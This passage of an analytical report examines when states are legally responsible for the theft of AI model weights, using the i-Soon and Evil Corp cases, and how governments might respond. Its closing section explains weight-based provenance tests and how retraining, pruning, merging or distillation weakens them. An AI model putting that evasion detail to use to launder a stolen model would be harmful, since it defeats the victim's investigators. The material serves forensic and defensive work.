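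The Commission accepts that a state's conduct, as well as its statements, may show that it has adopted an act as its own, and that a clear adoption can apply to the act from the beginning. Ireland goes further than most by suggesting that support, approval or acquiescence may be evidence that a state has taken ownership of a hack. If other governments accepted that view, a state that said nothing while its laboratory used a stolen model would find it harder to deny responsibility for the theft.

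### i-Soon: a contractor that also worked on speculation

i-Soon shows why a contractor's general relationship with a state doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular theft. Over the weekend of 16 February 2024, someone leaked a collection of the company's internal files. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* described how government demands for information on particular targets fed a competitive market of hackers for hire. SentinelOne could not say who had leaked the files or why, and at that point nobody had fully confirmed that they were authentic.

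The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which prosecutors made public in March 2025, charges eight people who had worked for i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It says the company dealt with at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, and billed them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These allegations have not been tested at trial.

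i-Soon allegedly did some of its hacking on instruction. In December 2016 a police officer in Chengdu, Wang Liyu, allegedly told the company to attack the website of a New York newspaper critical of the Chinese Communist Party. In May 2017 he gave i-Soon the site administrator's username and password, and within days an employee had copied emails belonging to the paper's chief editor. If the allegations are true, the attack on the website was China's act under Article 8, and giving i-Soon the password was also China's act under Article 4, because Wang is an official.

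In other cases i-Soon allegedly hacked first and looked for a customer later. In July 2022 its employees broke into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly. They then tried to sell the emails to several branches of the Ministry of State Security, using a message from members of a banned religious group to attract interest. On these facts the ministry had not ordered the intrusion, so it was not China's act, even though China's security services were i-Soon's main customers. At i-Soon's listed prices of at least $10,000 per inbox, selling 200 inboxes would bring in at least $2 million, so the company had good reason not to wait for an order.

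A state's responsibility can also change partway through an operation. i-Soon allegedly broke into the email server of a large American religious organisation and offered access to both ministries. At least one responded with further interest and directions. Any hacking done under those directions would be China's act, but the directions wouldn't make China responsible for the original intrusion.

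i-Soon itself would be hard to treat as an organ of the Chinese state, because it chose some of its own targets and sold to bureaus that sometimes worked independently of one another. The indictment also contains no sign that Chinese law had given the company public powers, which attribution under Article 5 requires.

A stolen model could also pass through a longer chain of sellers, from a thief to a broker to a state contractor. The Record quotes US prosecutors as saying that two other Chinese hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, sold stolen data to various customers, only some of whom had links to the Chinese government or military. Zhou allegedly used i-Soon to sell data that Yin had stolen. If a model were sold this way, proving that the contractor worked for the state would reveal little about who ordered the theft, or whether anyone did.

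### Evil Corp: tasks, family ties and protection

Evil Corp, the Russian gang under US sanctions since 2019, seems to have had closer personal ties to its state, but much less of the evidence is public. Its leader, Maksim Yakubets, is the son-in-law of Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior official of Russia's security service, the FSB. According to Computer Weekly, Benderskiy used his contacts to help Yakubets build ties with the Russian state. The US Treasury said in 2019 that Yakubets was working for the FSB as of 2017.

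In October 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) said that before 2019, Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. The Record quotes the agency as saying the relationship went beyond the usual "protection, payoffs and racketeering". But teiss' *UK sanctions cyber crime gang it says Russia charged with attacking NATO* notes that the NCA gave no further details of the operations.

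Those details matter because Article 8 applies to each operation separately, not to a gang as a whole. If an officer told Evil Corp to break into a particular ministry, that intrusion was Russia's act. The gang also stole more than $100 million from banks and their customers, and nothing the NCA published suggests that Russia ordered those thefts. If Evil Corp had stolen an AI model in 2018, the NCA's statement would have been a good reason to look for a Russian order, but it wouldn't have proved that one existed.

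After the United States indicted Yakubets in December 2019, Benderskiy used his influence in Moscow to protect the gang. As a former official acting for his family, he was not an organ of the state. But police are state organs, so Russia would be responsible for their inaction if they left the gang alone at his request when the law required them to act. That inaction alone would not make Russia responsible for the gang's crimes.

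British and American officials relied mainly on intelligence that they have only summarised, while the i-Soon leak exposed the company's internal records. A government trying to persuade others of a sponsor's role in a model theft would much prefer to have records like i-Soon's. But it can't count on a leak, and intelligence agencies may refuse to release comparable messages they hold.

### One theft in four versions

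In each invented case below, hackers in Country A copy the weights of a leading model, and a laboratory run by Country D's government later has them. The table gives the likely legal result if all the facts are known.

| What happened | Is the break-in a state's act? | What the state may still answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Country D ordered the theft and paid in advance | Yes, Country D's, because the hackers followed its instructions | The break-in itself |
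| A contractor stole the model on speculation and sold it to Country D | No | Country D's purchase, and any hacking it ordered afterwards |
| A gang that Country A tolerated stole the model | No | Country A's own failure to act |
| An independent gang stole the model, and Country D later used it | No | Country D's own use of the model |

**Ordered and paid for in advance.** An officer from the laboratory names the model to a broker and pays a deposit, and the broker hires a gang. Under Article 8, the theft counts as the state's act if the gang was "in fact" acting on the state's instructions, and the wording doesn't require the gang to know whose instructions they were. Using a broker therefore doesn't remove Country D's legal responsibility, but it makes that responsibility much harder to prove, because the victim's government has to link the officer to the broker and the broker to the gang.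 If the gang also copies two other companies' models to sell for itself, those thefts are probably outside the instructions.

A state could try to avoid giving an order by spreading word that it will pay $5 million for any leading model. Its responsibility for a resulting theft is less certain. A reward open to everyone looks more like encouragement than an instruction to carry out a particular operation, and encouragement isn't enough under Article 8. An offer to one contractor for one named model is much closer to an order, even if the officer making it avoids saying "steal".

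**Stolen on speculation and sold.** A contractor that often works for Country D copies the model in March and offers it to the laboratory in June. Country D gave no instructions in March, and its other contracts with the contractor don't show that it controlled this operation. The official who buys the model is an organ of Country D, so the purchase is Country D's act, but it is a separate act from the break-in.

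A state that buys a stolen model does not necessarily adopt the theft either. Adopting the theft means accepting it as the state's own conduct, and a state that buys in secret usually disowns it. Chen and colleagues also conclude that passively benefiting from someone else's conduct is not enough. Buying is hardly passive, but the state has sought the model, not responsibility for how the seller got it.

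The Tehran case also differs because the hostages were still prisoners when Iran approved their detention. Copying a model ends when the last file arrives. Under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's text (2001), a completed breach doesn't continue merely because its effects do, and the laboratory's possession of the weights is probably such an effect. But if the contractor still has access to the AI company's network in June and steals the next version on the laboratory's instructions, the second theft is Country D's act.

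Governments have openly bought stolen data before. In 2010 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid about €2.5 million for a disc of Swiss bank customers' details, which it used to pursue tax evaders. Switzerland later issued arrest warrants for three German tax inspectors. Swiss prosecutors said they suspected that someone in Germany had given specific orders to spy on the bank, which would have been more serious than buying data that had already been stolen. The criminal investigation did not rule on Germany's responsibility as a state, but it involved the same distinction between ordering a theft and buying what was stolen.

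However, a government that pays for a model it knows is stolen, retrains it and puts it into service has done much more than express approval. If it also promises to protect the contractor, a court might infer that it has adopted the theft as its own. Chen and colleagues cite a suggestion that a state may adopt a hack by using its own cyber forces to shield the operation from attempts to stop it. If Country D's military defended the thieves' server against a police takedown while the files were still being transferred, the case for adoption would be considerably stronger than if the laboratory had only paid an invoice.

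**Stolen by a tolerated gang.** Country A's police know where the gang works and leave it alone because it robs only foreigners. Chatham House concludes that a state which tolerates hackers, or gently encourages them from a distance, isn't responsible under Article 8 for what they do. Country A may have breached its own duty to stop them, known as due diligence, though governments disagree about whether that duty is binding in cyberspace.

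The answer is less clear if an intelligence officer in Country A gives the gang working passwords and lets it choose which company to rob. Handing over the passwords is Country A's act, just as arming the contras was an act of the United States, but the break-in may still be the gang's alone. The Commission's rule on aid and assistance doesn't make Country A responsible for the break-in, because it covers only states that help other states break the law.

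**Stolen by an independent gang and used later.** The gang demands a ransom and publishes the weights when the company refuses to pay. The laboratory in Country D downloads them, as do thousands of other people. This is the weakest case for responsibility, since Country D didn't even pay the thieves. A minister who calls the leak a gift to his country's engineers approves of the result but doesn't adopt the theft as the state's own. However, the state may become responsible for the theft, despite having had no part in it, if he says that the country's volunteers carried it out on the state's behalf.

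The victim's government may find the same model in the same laboratory in all four cases. To tell them apart, it needs to know when the laboratory first named the model, when money first changed hands and who supplied the access. A similar problem of timing weakened the espionage case against Linwei Ding. A chat log from the month before a break-in could be more useful than years of records of business between a contractor and an agency.

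### A state's act may still be lawful

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is legally attributable to it and also breaches one of its international obligations. Hacking into a company is a crime under the victim country's law, but that doesn't make it a breach of international law.

No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, and most governments do it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide by a group of international lawyers, concludes that cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, although the method used may. To call a model theft unlawful, a government would therefore have to find another rule that the thieves had broken.

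The most obvious rule that the theft might break is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. France said in 2019 that an unauthorised intrusion into French systems by another state might violate its sovereignty. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty doesn't create a specific rule against such intrusions. Many lawyers who recognise such a rule look for damage or a loss of function, but copying a model leaves the original working. The argument for a violation is stronger if a foreign state's agent enters the country and plugs a device into the company's machines, because the foreign state has then operated on another state's territory without permission.

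A state must also not use coercion to intervene in another state's affairs. Secretly copying a company's files doesn't force that company's government to do anything. If Country D threatened to publish a dangerous model unless the government dropped its sanctions, the threat would look much more like coercion than the theft did.

In 2015 G20 leaders agreed that no country should conduct or support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. This was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and a state could claim that it wanted the model for military research instead. If the hackers also encrypted the company's machines or disrupted a hospital that used the same cloud provider, the victim's government might have a better legal claim over that damage than over the loss of the model.

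Chatham House found that governments had often blamed other states for hacking, but that none had explicitly said in a public accusation that the hacking broke international law. It suggests that they fear retaliation, lack evidence or want to keep their own freedom to act. The last reason probably applies especially to AI. The United States has many of the leading AI companies and some of the world's most capable intelligence agencies, so a rule against copying valuable files from foreign networks would protect its companies but also restrict its spies.

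Even in the clearest of the four cases, with a written order and a deposit, the victim's government could therefore prove that the theft was Country D's act and still struggle to show that Country D had broken the law. It could justifiably blame Country D in public and take other unfriendly but lawful measures, but its legal basis for countermeasures would be doubtful.

### Proposals to lower the threshold

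Critics of the effective control test argue that it suits an older kind of proxy. As Chatham House explains, the test dates from a time when armed groups relied on states for guns and tanks, which gave states a means of controlling them. Hackers can buy their tools cheaply from other criminals, so a state can benefit from a hacking group without gaining the sort of control that courts look for. Opinio Juris adds that no case before the International Court of Justice has ever met the test.

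One proposal is to apply the overall control test to cyber operations. Chen and colleagues accept that this could become a special rule if enough states adopted it in practice and regarded it as law, but conclude that this hasn't happened yet. The change would help most where a state had trained and paid an organised gang and taken part in its planning. The state would then be responsible for a model theft even if nobody could find the order for that particular break-in.

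The overall control test would make less difference to the four versions of the theft than its supporters might hope. The theft that the state ordered is already attributable to it. A state that only tolerates a gang, or later uses what the gang stole, doesn't have overall control of it. For the contractor working on speculation, the result would depend on whether Country D helped to plan the company's activities or was merely a customer. i-Soon's clients gave it work and bought its stolen data, but the company seems to have run its own business. The test also applies only to organised groups, and many hackers work together too loosely to qualify.

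Some scholars would go further and hold a state responsible when it has "soft control" over hackers, meaning that it influences them through shared aims rather than a chain of command. This would cover more of the relationships that states use to deny involvement, but it could also make a government responsible for admirers who act on their own. Governments that welcome friendly hackers would have reason to resist such a rule. Ukraine is one example, as its volunteer IT Army attacks Russian targets.

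The International Court of Justice's objection in the Bosnian case applies to both proposals, since each would hold states responsible for conduct they had not chosen. A looser test would also permit more countermeasures in cases where the link between the state and the thieves is weaker. According to CCDCOE, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks international law, even if its mistake was reasonable. But a strict test leaves victims to bear the losses from deniable thefts, and gives a careful sponsor a strong reason to keep its distance from the hackers.

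A third proposal would shift the burden of proof to the state where the hackers' servers were located. Its supporters argue that this state can inspect the machines and question their owners, while the victim can't. But a gang could then frame almost any country by renting a server there, and the accused government would have to prove it had not given an order. Chen and colleagues found no basis for this shift in existing law.

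Chatham House expects that changing the rules would take years even if governments wanted to, and governments that benefit from deniable hackers do not want to. It suggests concentrating instead on states that harbour or incite hackers on their territory. In the case of the tolerated gang, that would put pressure on Country A but do little about Country D, which has the model and may not harbour any hackers.

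## Acting abroad when no state can be held responsible

A government often can't show that any state ordered or controlled a model theft, and sometimes no state did. The stolen files may be on a server abroad, where the thieves can sell or publish them at any time. The victim's government can ask the countries concerned to act. If they don't, international law offers a few narrow grounds on which the government could act there itself.

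### Asking for help

Gangs often rent servers outside the country they live in, so the victim's government may need to ask two countries for help. The country with the server can disconnect it within hours and usually has no reason to protect the gang. The host state, where the thieves live, is best placed to question and arrest them but may be less willing to help.

A first request should cover only what the police can do immediately, such as disconnecting the server, preserving its disks and logs, and finding out who rents it. An engineer in the other country should be able to check the claim independently, which requires the server's address, the times of the transfers, extracts from the company's network logs and hashes of the stolen files, but no part of the model.

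Asking another state for help with a stolen model carries an unusual risk, because officials who learn where a leading model is stored may take a copy for their own government. Officials close to the gang may also warn it. The victim's government could describe the files only as stolen company data, but police who don't know what is at stake may not act quickly. If the victim's government distrusts the state where the gang is based, it should probably first approach the country where the server is.

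A 2021 report by United Nations experts says that a state affected by activity from another state's territory should notify that state, which should acknowledge receipt and make every reasonable effort to help establish the facts. Acknowledging the notice doesn't mean agreeing with it, and sending it doesn't amount to accusing the other government of being behind the activity, so a cautious host state can cooperate without admitting anything. The report also asks states to respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks on another state's critical infrastructure. Each state decides which of its industries are critical, so a government could strengthen its future requests by designating its leading AI developers as critical infrastructure before a theft happens.

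Silence is hard to interpret, because the notified state may be hostile or may simply have nobody on duty who understands the request. An outright refusal is more informative, but still weak evidence that the government was involved in the theft. CCDCOE's *Scenario 14* describes a fictional state that praises a ransomware gang and refuses to extradite its members, partly because the state's constitution forbids it. The praise and the refusal are not enough to attribute the gang's conduct to the state.

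The victim's government should record when its request arrived, set a deadline that fits the danger and offer technical help. A host state that has received the server's address and refused help disconnecting it can't easily claim that it didn't know or couldn't act.

### The duty not to let others use one's territory

Those two excuses matter because of the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, yet it had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states, a duty lawyers call due diligence.

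The Court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines from Albanian waters without permission three weeks after the explosions. The Royal Navy had done this partly to secure evidence. A government that breaks into a foreign server to collect evidence may face much the same objection.

UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) draws two conditions from the Corfu judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and it must realistically be able to prevent or reduce it by reasonable action. In 2015 a group of UN experts applied the idea to hacking. Under their voluntary norm, a government that knows someone on its territory is using digital means to commit an internationally wrongful act should not let it go on. The 2021 report added that a state which knows of such an act, or is notified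 of it in good faith, should take all reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and deal with it.

Governments disagree about whether they have a binding duty to act against harmful cyber activity from their territory. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland among those that say they do. Israel says the duty is not yet binding in cyberspace, and Britain sees too little state practice to establish it. Canada is still studying the question. The United States has also not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, although it believes a state notified of harmful activity must take reasonable steps. In *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace*, updated in June 2025, the New Zealand Government calls the matter unsettled but expects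 states to respond to credible notice.

This split is awkward for AI companies because many of the leading ones are American. If the United States accused a host state of breaching due diligence, the host state could reply that the United States has never accepted the duty as binding. A joint request with Germany or Japan might be harder to dismiss. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, but its work is at an early stage. According to UNIDIR, the Commission's first report acknowledges that the duty's legal character is unclear.

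The governments that accept the duty mostly agree on its limits. A state doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks, and it isn't in breach if it makes a proper effort and fails. Poorer states are allowed to do less, though Austria says every state should at least tell the victim's government what it has learned. Norway and several others hold a state responsible if it knew or should have known about the activity. Norway says it is easier to show that a state should have known if the hackers used familiar, easily detected malware. New Zealand would require actual knowledge, which is another reason to send a formal notice.

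Model theft less clearly meets the requirement that the activity infringe a right of the victim's state and cause it serious harm. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic accept that the harm need not be physical, and the spread of a dangerous model could do serious harm. The infringed right is harder to identify. Even a state may break no rule by copying a company's files, and Schmitt and Watts (2016) argue in *Beyond state-centrism* that only states can violate sovereignty. If a government could lawfully copy the weights, it is hard to explain why another government must stop a gang from doing so.

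Costa Rica takes a broader view that would help the victim. It recognises a separate duty to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment in other states, including harm caused by digital means, even if the activity breaks no rule of international law. Under that approach, a host state that knew a gang was about to publish a dangerous model would have to act, whatever the legal status of the original theft. It is unclear how many other governments would agree.

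### Countermeasures for the host state's own failure

If Country A accepts the duty, has the server's address and does nothing, it commits a breach of its own. The victim's government doesn't have to prove that Country A had effective control of the thieves, or any link to them. Switzerland and Denmark say that such a breach can justify countermeasures, and Switzerland would allow them inside or outside cyberspace. The victim's government might, for instance, suspend landing rights for Country A's airlines under an aviation treaty until Country A's police disconnect the server.

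The countermeasure has to be proportionate to Country A's failure. Ignoring a warning for a week is much less serious than ordering the theft, so the response would have to be milder. The victim's government should lift the countermeasure once Country A's police act. Before taking countermeasures, it must normally demand compliance, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement if it urgently needs to protect its rights, as it might if advance notice would give the gang time to move the files.

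Breaking into the server to delete the model is harder to justify as a countermeasure than suspending a treaty. Deletion does Country A's job instead of pressing Country A to do it, and countermeasures should be reversible where possible. The state that breaks in may also misjudge Country A, whose police may have kept quiet because they were preparing a raid. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* considers a government that enters computers abroad after failing to get cooperation, and accepts that this could be a lawful countermeasure, but only if the other state really is responsible.

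Countermeasures also cannot justify action against a country that has done nothing wrong. If the server is in a country that is trying to help but lacks the staff to act before the gang publishes the model, the victim's government needs a different legal ground for acting there.

### The plea of necessity

In March 1967 the Liberian-registered oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission treats this as an example of necessity, a narrow excuse for breaching an obligation in an emergency. Schaller's *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* explains that a state may plead necessity even if no other state is to blame, because the plea requires neither attribution nor earlier unlawful conduct.

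Suppose a gang in Country A has put a stolen leading model on a rented server in Country E and threatens to publish it at midnight on Friday. On Wednesday, the victim's government asks both countries for help and hears nothing. The government's hackers could break into the server and delete the files. To excuse that intrusion, the government would have to meet the conditions in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

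The company's profits are unlikely to count as an **essential interest**. Among the government views collected in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, the Netherlands mentions electricity, water and banking, and Germany includes protecting citizens against serious physical harm. The case therefore depends on what the model can do. The government would have a good argument if tests showed that the model could help unskilled people make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, but a weak one if it was merely the best available model for writing software.

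**A grave and imminent peril.** A Friday publication deadline makes the model's release imminent, but an opponent could argue that the real peril is later misuse, which may be months away. The International Court of Justice has accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain enough. But in 1997 it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube over environmental fears, because the dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The Czech Republic requires evidence that clearly establishes the peril, but not a full estimate of the damage. A government would do well to have its model's test results ready before any theft.

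**The only way.** A plea of necessity fails if the government had another lawful option, even one that costs more or is less convenient. If the hosting company would disconnect the server on request, the government must ask it. *Scenario 14* argues against treating ransomware as a use of force partly because victims could have avoided the consequences by paying. A similar objection to the plea is weaker for a stolen model, because paying the ransom buys only an unverifiable promise to delete the files. Two days of silence from Country E would help the government's case, particularly if the government had tried every emergency contact.

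**No serious harm to other states' essential interests.** Deleting one gang's files would rarely cause such harm, but shutting down the whole data centre that hosts them might, if a hospital or payment system depended on it. Schaller raises a similar concern about operations that disable communications across a region, because an action that is lawful towards one state may breach obligations to others.

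A state also can't use the plea if it contributed substantially to the emergency. A company's weak passwords probably wouldn't count against its government, but they might if the government had been running the company's security.

The case depends most on when the first copy is made. The table compares four situations, assuming that the model is dangerous and that neither the police nor the hosting company will act in time.

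| Situation | What deleting the server's files could achieve | Prospects for the plea |
|---|---|---|
| The server holds the only known copy, and the gang will publish it on Friday | Prevent publication | Reasonable |
| The server holds the only known copy, and the gang is about to sell it secretly to a laboratory | Prevent the sale | Weaker, because the harm is slower and harder to prove |
| A buyer has moved a copy to a second server | Little, unless the government can reach both copies | Doubtful, and each intrusion needs its own justification |
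| Thousands of people have downloaded the model | Almost nothing | Practically none |

The government won't know for certain whether the server holds the only copy of the model. If it believes there is a 70% chance that it does, deleting the files would still leave a 30% chance that someone else has the model. Article 25 doesn't specify how likely an operation must be to succeed, but one with a 70% chance of preventing disaster is easier to defend than one with a 10% chance.

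### Doubts about necessity, and why self-defence doesn't fit

Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The plea of necessity*, call necessity an "oft overlooked response option" to hostile cyber operations. In statements collected by CCDCOE, eight governments accept that it may be available: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. More than 100 states have published positions on international law in cyberspace, alone or jointly, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026). A state's silence on necessity doesn't mean that it rejects the plea, but no government appears to have publicly invoked necessity to justify an actual cyber operation.

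Supporters of the plea of necessity can point to Norway, which says that a state may, under certain conditions, disrupt an internationally wrongful cyber operation that runs on infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. But a gang's theft may not be internationally wrongful, in which case Norway's example would not cover it. Sweden expects the plea to succeed only rarely, and Germany warns against assuming too quickly that an interest is essential.

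Caution about the necessity plea is justified because the government that fears the model also decides whether the peril is grave enough, and it has a strong incentive to overstate that peril when a valuable company is at risk. If necessity excused breaking into any foreign server that held a stolen model, other states could use the same argument against data they considered dangerous, such as the files of exiled dissidents. Even if the plea succeeds, the government may owe compensation for damage to an innocent hosting company.

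Some governments might not need the plea of necessity. New Zealand says that territorial sovereignty doesn't prohibit necessary defensive measures with minimally destructive effects against malicious hackers. Deleting only the stolen files would seem to qualify. France, by contrast, might see such an intrusion as a violation of its sovereignty. A government could therefore order an operation it considers lawful but that the country where the server is located considers unlawful.

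Self-defence is even less likely to apply, because it requires an armed attack or the imminent threat of one. New Zealand's example of such an attack is a hack that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling, causing serious damage and deaths. Copying weights causes neither, and if someone later used the model to cause deaths, that would be a separate act, probably by people other than the thieves. France also rejects the view that a victim may use force in self-defence against a state merely because that state is unwilling or unable to stop hackers on its territory.

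### TrickBot and REvil

Governments have disrupted criminals in uncooperative countries without settling these legal questions. *Domestic and international approaches to combating ransomware* (van Benthem and Radu, 2026) warns that enforcing the law abroad can conflict with other states' sovereignty, but the United States has carried out such enforcement more than once.

TrickBot was a network of more than a million infected computers that ransomware gangs used to get into organisations. On 22 September 2020, and again on 1 October, someone sent many of those computers false instructions that cut them off from the criminals' servers. News reports attributed this to US Cyber Command, which wanted to protect that November's election and did not expect to destroy the network permanently. Microsoft separately obtained a US court order and within about a week reported that it and its partners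 had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. The operators kept rebuilding, and at the end of October US agencies warned hospitals of an imminent threat from ransomware that used TrickBot.

The operation probably achieved its main aim of getting through the election without a major ransomware attack, although nobody can know whether one would have happened otherwise. A few days' disruption could also help after a model theft, but only if the police used the time to reach the copies.

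The campaign against REvil combined hacking with diplomacy. After the gang attacked Kaseya's customers in July 2021, President Biden telephoned President Putin and urged him to act against criminals disrupting American businesses. When a reporter asked whether the United States might attack the criminals' servers, Biden said yes. REvil's sites went offline four days after the call, for reasons that remain unclear. The gang returned in September, reportedly restoring its systems from backups that investigators had compromised. In October, according to news reports, Cyber Command diverted traffic from REvil's site after a foreign partner had broken into the gang's servers. One of the gang's leaders wrote on a criminal forum that someone had compromised the server and was looking for him, and then he left.

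The United States published no detailed legal justification for either operation. It may have thought it needed none, since the Pentagon's top lawyer has, according to CCDCOE, partly endorsed Britain's view that sovereignty is not a separate rule. The two cases are therefore better evidence of what the United States is prepared to do than of any agreement on due diligence or necessity.

Russia arrested 14 REvil suspects in January 2022, six months after the call. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that only eight were brought to court. Four of them received sentences of up to six and a half years in October 2024. All four were convicted of illegally handling payments, and two were also convicted of using and distributing malware, according to Paganini (2024), in *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money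 laundering*.

The other four were convicted in June 2025 of trafficking stolen card data and using malware to commit fraud. The court sentenced them to five years but released them immediately because they had already spent enough time in detention. It also ordered the seizure of three luxury cars and, from one defendant, more than $1 million in cash. The case had nothing to do with REvil's ransomware attacks. By contrast, a US court in 2024 sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian whom Polish police had arrested over the Kaseya attack, to more than 13 years.

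American pressure led to arrests in Russia, which rarely prosecutes its own hackers. But the arrests took six months, which is too long when a gang could sell a stolen model sooner, and the United States had little influence over the trials once relations collapsed over Ukraine. A host state that arrests model thieves may also question them about the stolen files for its own benefit. The victim's government should therefore ask first for the server holding the model and any copies, and treat arrests as a separate matter.

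### Pressure that needs no legal attribution

A government can always respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts. New Zealand says this is possible whether or not anyone has broken international law. Denmark likewise accepts diplomatic, economic and political responses to hostile conduct that isn't illegal. The victim's government could expel the host state's diplomats, refuse visas to its officials, stop voluntary aid or warn its own companies against using data centres there. It could also withhold export licences for AI chips, unless a treaty obliges it to grant them. It should check its trade agreements first, because a measure that breaks one is no longer retorsion and needs a legal excuse.

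The victim's government can threaten to suspend the host state's chip licences without proving that the state controlled the thieves, but vague demands are easy to ignore. Demanding that the police disconnect a named server by a set date gives the host state something it can do quickly, and gives the victim's government a clear reason to withdraw the threat once it is done. The threat is most likely to work if the host state gains little from sheltering the gang. If its own laboratories want the model, it may decide that a copy is worth more than the licences.

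## Testing whether another model was built from the stolen one

A laboratory that obtains a stolen model can rename it, train it a little further and claim to have built it. If investigators haven't found the broker or the payments, the model may be their only evidence of a link to the theft. Provenance tests compare two models to estimate whether one was derived from the other.

The strongest tests need both sets of weights. Investigators might have these because the laboratory published its model or the police seized a copy. They can compare the weights directly, or give both models the same text and compare their activations, the intermediate values a model calculates on the way to an answer. If the laboratory only offers its model as an online service, outsiders have to rely on the model's answers.

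The victim may not want an outside expert to hold its weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that samples a model's weights at fixed positions and condenses the result into a file of about 1.5 MB. An independent laboratory could compare two such files without holding a full copy of either model.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Before training starts, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of their starting values. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses those traces to test the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that two models' weights are statistically independent. The weights are independent if the models started from separate sets of random numbers, even if their developers used the same design and training data.

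The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, small calculating elements that each have their own row of weights. A layer contains thousands of them, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in a separately trained model, but it does resemble unit 5 in a copy, because further training adjusts the units without reordering them.

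The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure the similarity between every row of weights in one and every row in the other.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner.
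4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would score at least this high.

Suppose a layer has five units, and the first three pair with their counterparts in the other model while the last two are swapped. Then Σd² is 2 and r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. An r near 1 suggests a copy, and unrelated models should have an r near 0.

The p-value comes from shuffling the units of one model, for example 99 times, and repeating the comparison each time. If the models are independent, training was as likely to produce any of the shuffled copies as the original, so the original's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 scores. If it ranks first, the p-value is 1/100.

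A smaller p-value would take more shuffles, but statisticians already know how r behaves when the order is random, so Zhu and colleagues calculate the p-value directly. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units in each of these layers, so even an r of 0.1 would occur by chance less than once in 10^30 tries. Zhu and colleagues then combine the results from all the layers.

Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the same design, the test picked out all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10^-307). Comparisons of Llama 2 with four separately trained models gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.60, as one would expect from chance. Two further models that differed only in their random starting numbers and the order of their training data also produced no false match. Comparing outputs worked much worse. Meta built Code Llama from Llama 2, yet its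 answers were less like Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models.

The p-values are valid whatever data the suspect model was trained on, so its makers can't explain away a match by saying that everyone trains on the same public text. But the test shows only that two models share an origin, not which came first or whether both descend from a third. If the stolen model is a customised version of a freely available one, its weights will match those of thousands of legitimate models. The victim would instead have to compare the changes it made to the public model with the suspect's changes.

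### What happens when the recipient changes the model

Ordinary further training does little to hide a model's origin. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, went through another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount, and Zhu and colleagues still detected the link. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared four weight-based methods on models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the usual final stages of training. The similarity scores stayed above 0.99. But separately built models from the same series also scored higher than unrelated models, because they shared a design and a training process.

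Older methods are less dependable. *SELF* (2025) detected fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2 that two versions of an earlier method missed.

Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller, which prevents a simple row-by-row comparison. Zhu and colleagues devised a second test that pairs the two models' units twice, using two kinds of activation, and checks whether the pairings agree. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 models. They also replaced and retrained 32 blocks of a Llama 2 descendant, one at a time, and still found the link in every block. A determined recipient could retrain many blocks at once, which would make the link harder to detect. The test also lacks a mathematical guarantee, though its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like genuine p-values.

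A recipient can also merge models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the shares in one merge as 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, where the published recipe was 36%, 34% and 30%. They had to supply a list of candidate ancestors first. Their tool also returned "no match" for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48, because the tool couldn't line up the layers.

Comparing weights cannot show that a model was distilled from the stolen one. The student model starts from its own random numbers, so Zhu and colleagues define it as independent. A laboratory could distil the stolen model in private and then delete the stolen files, though it would have to pay to train the student.

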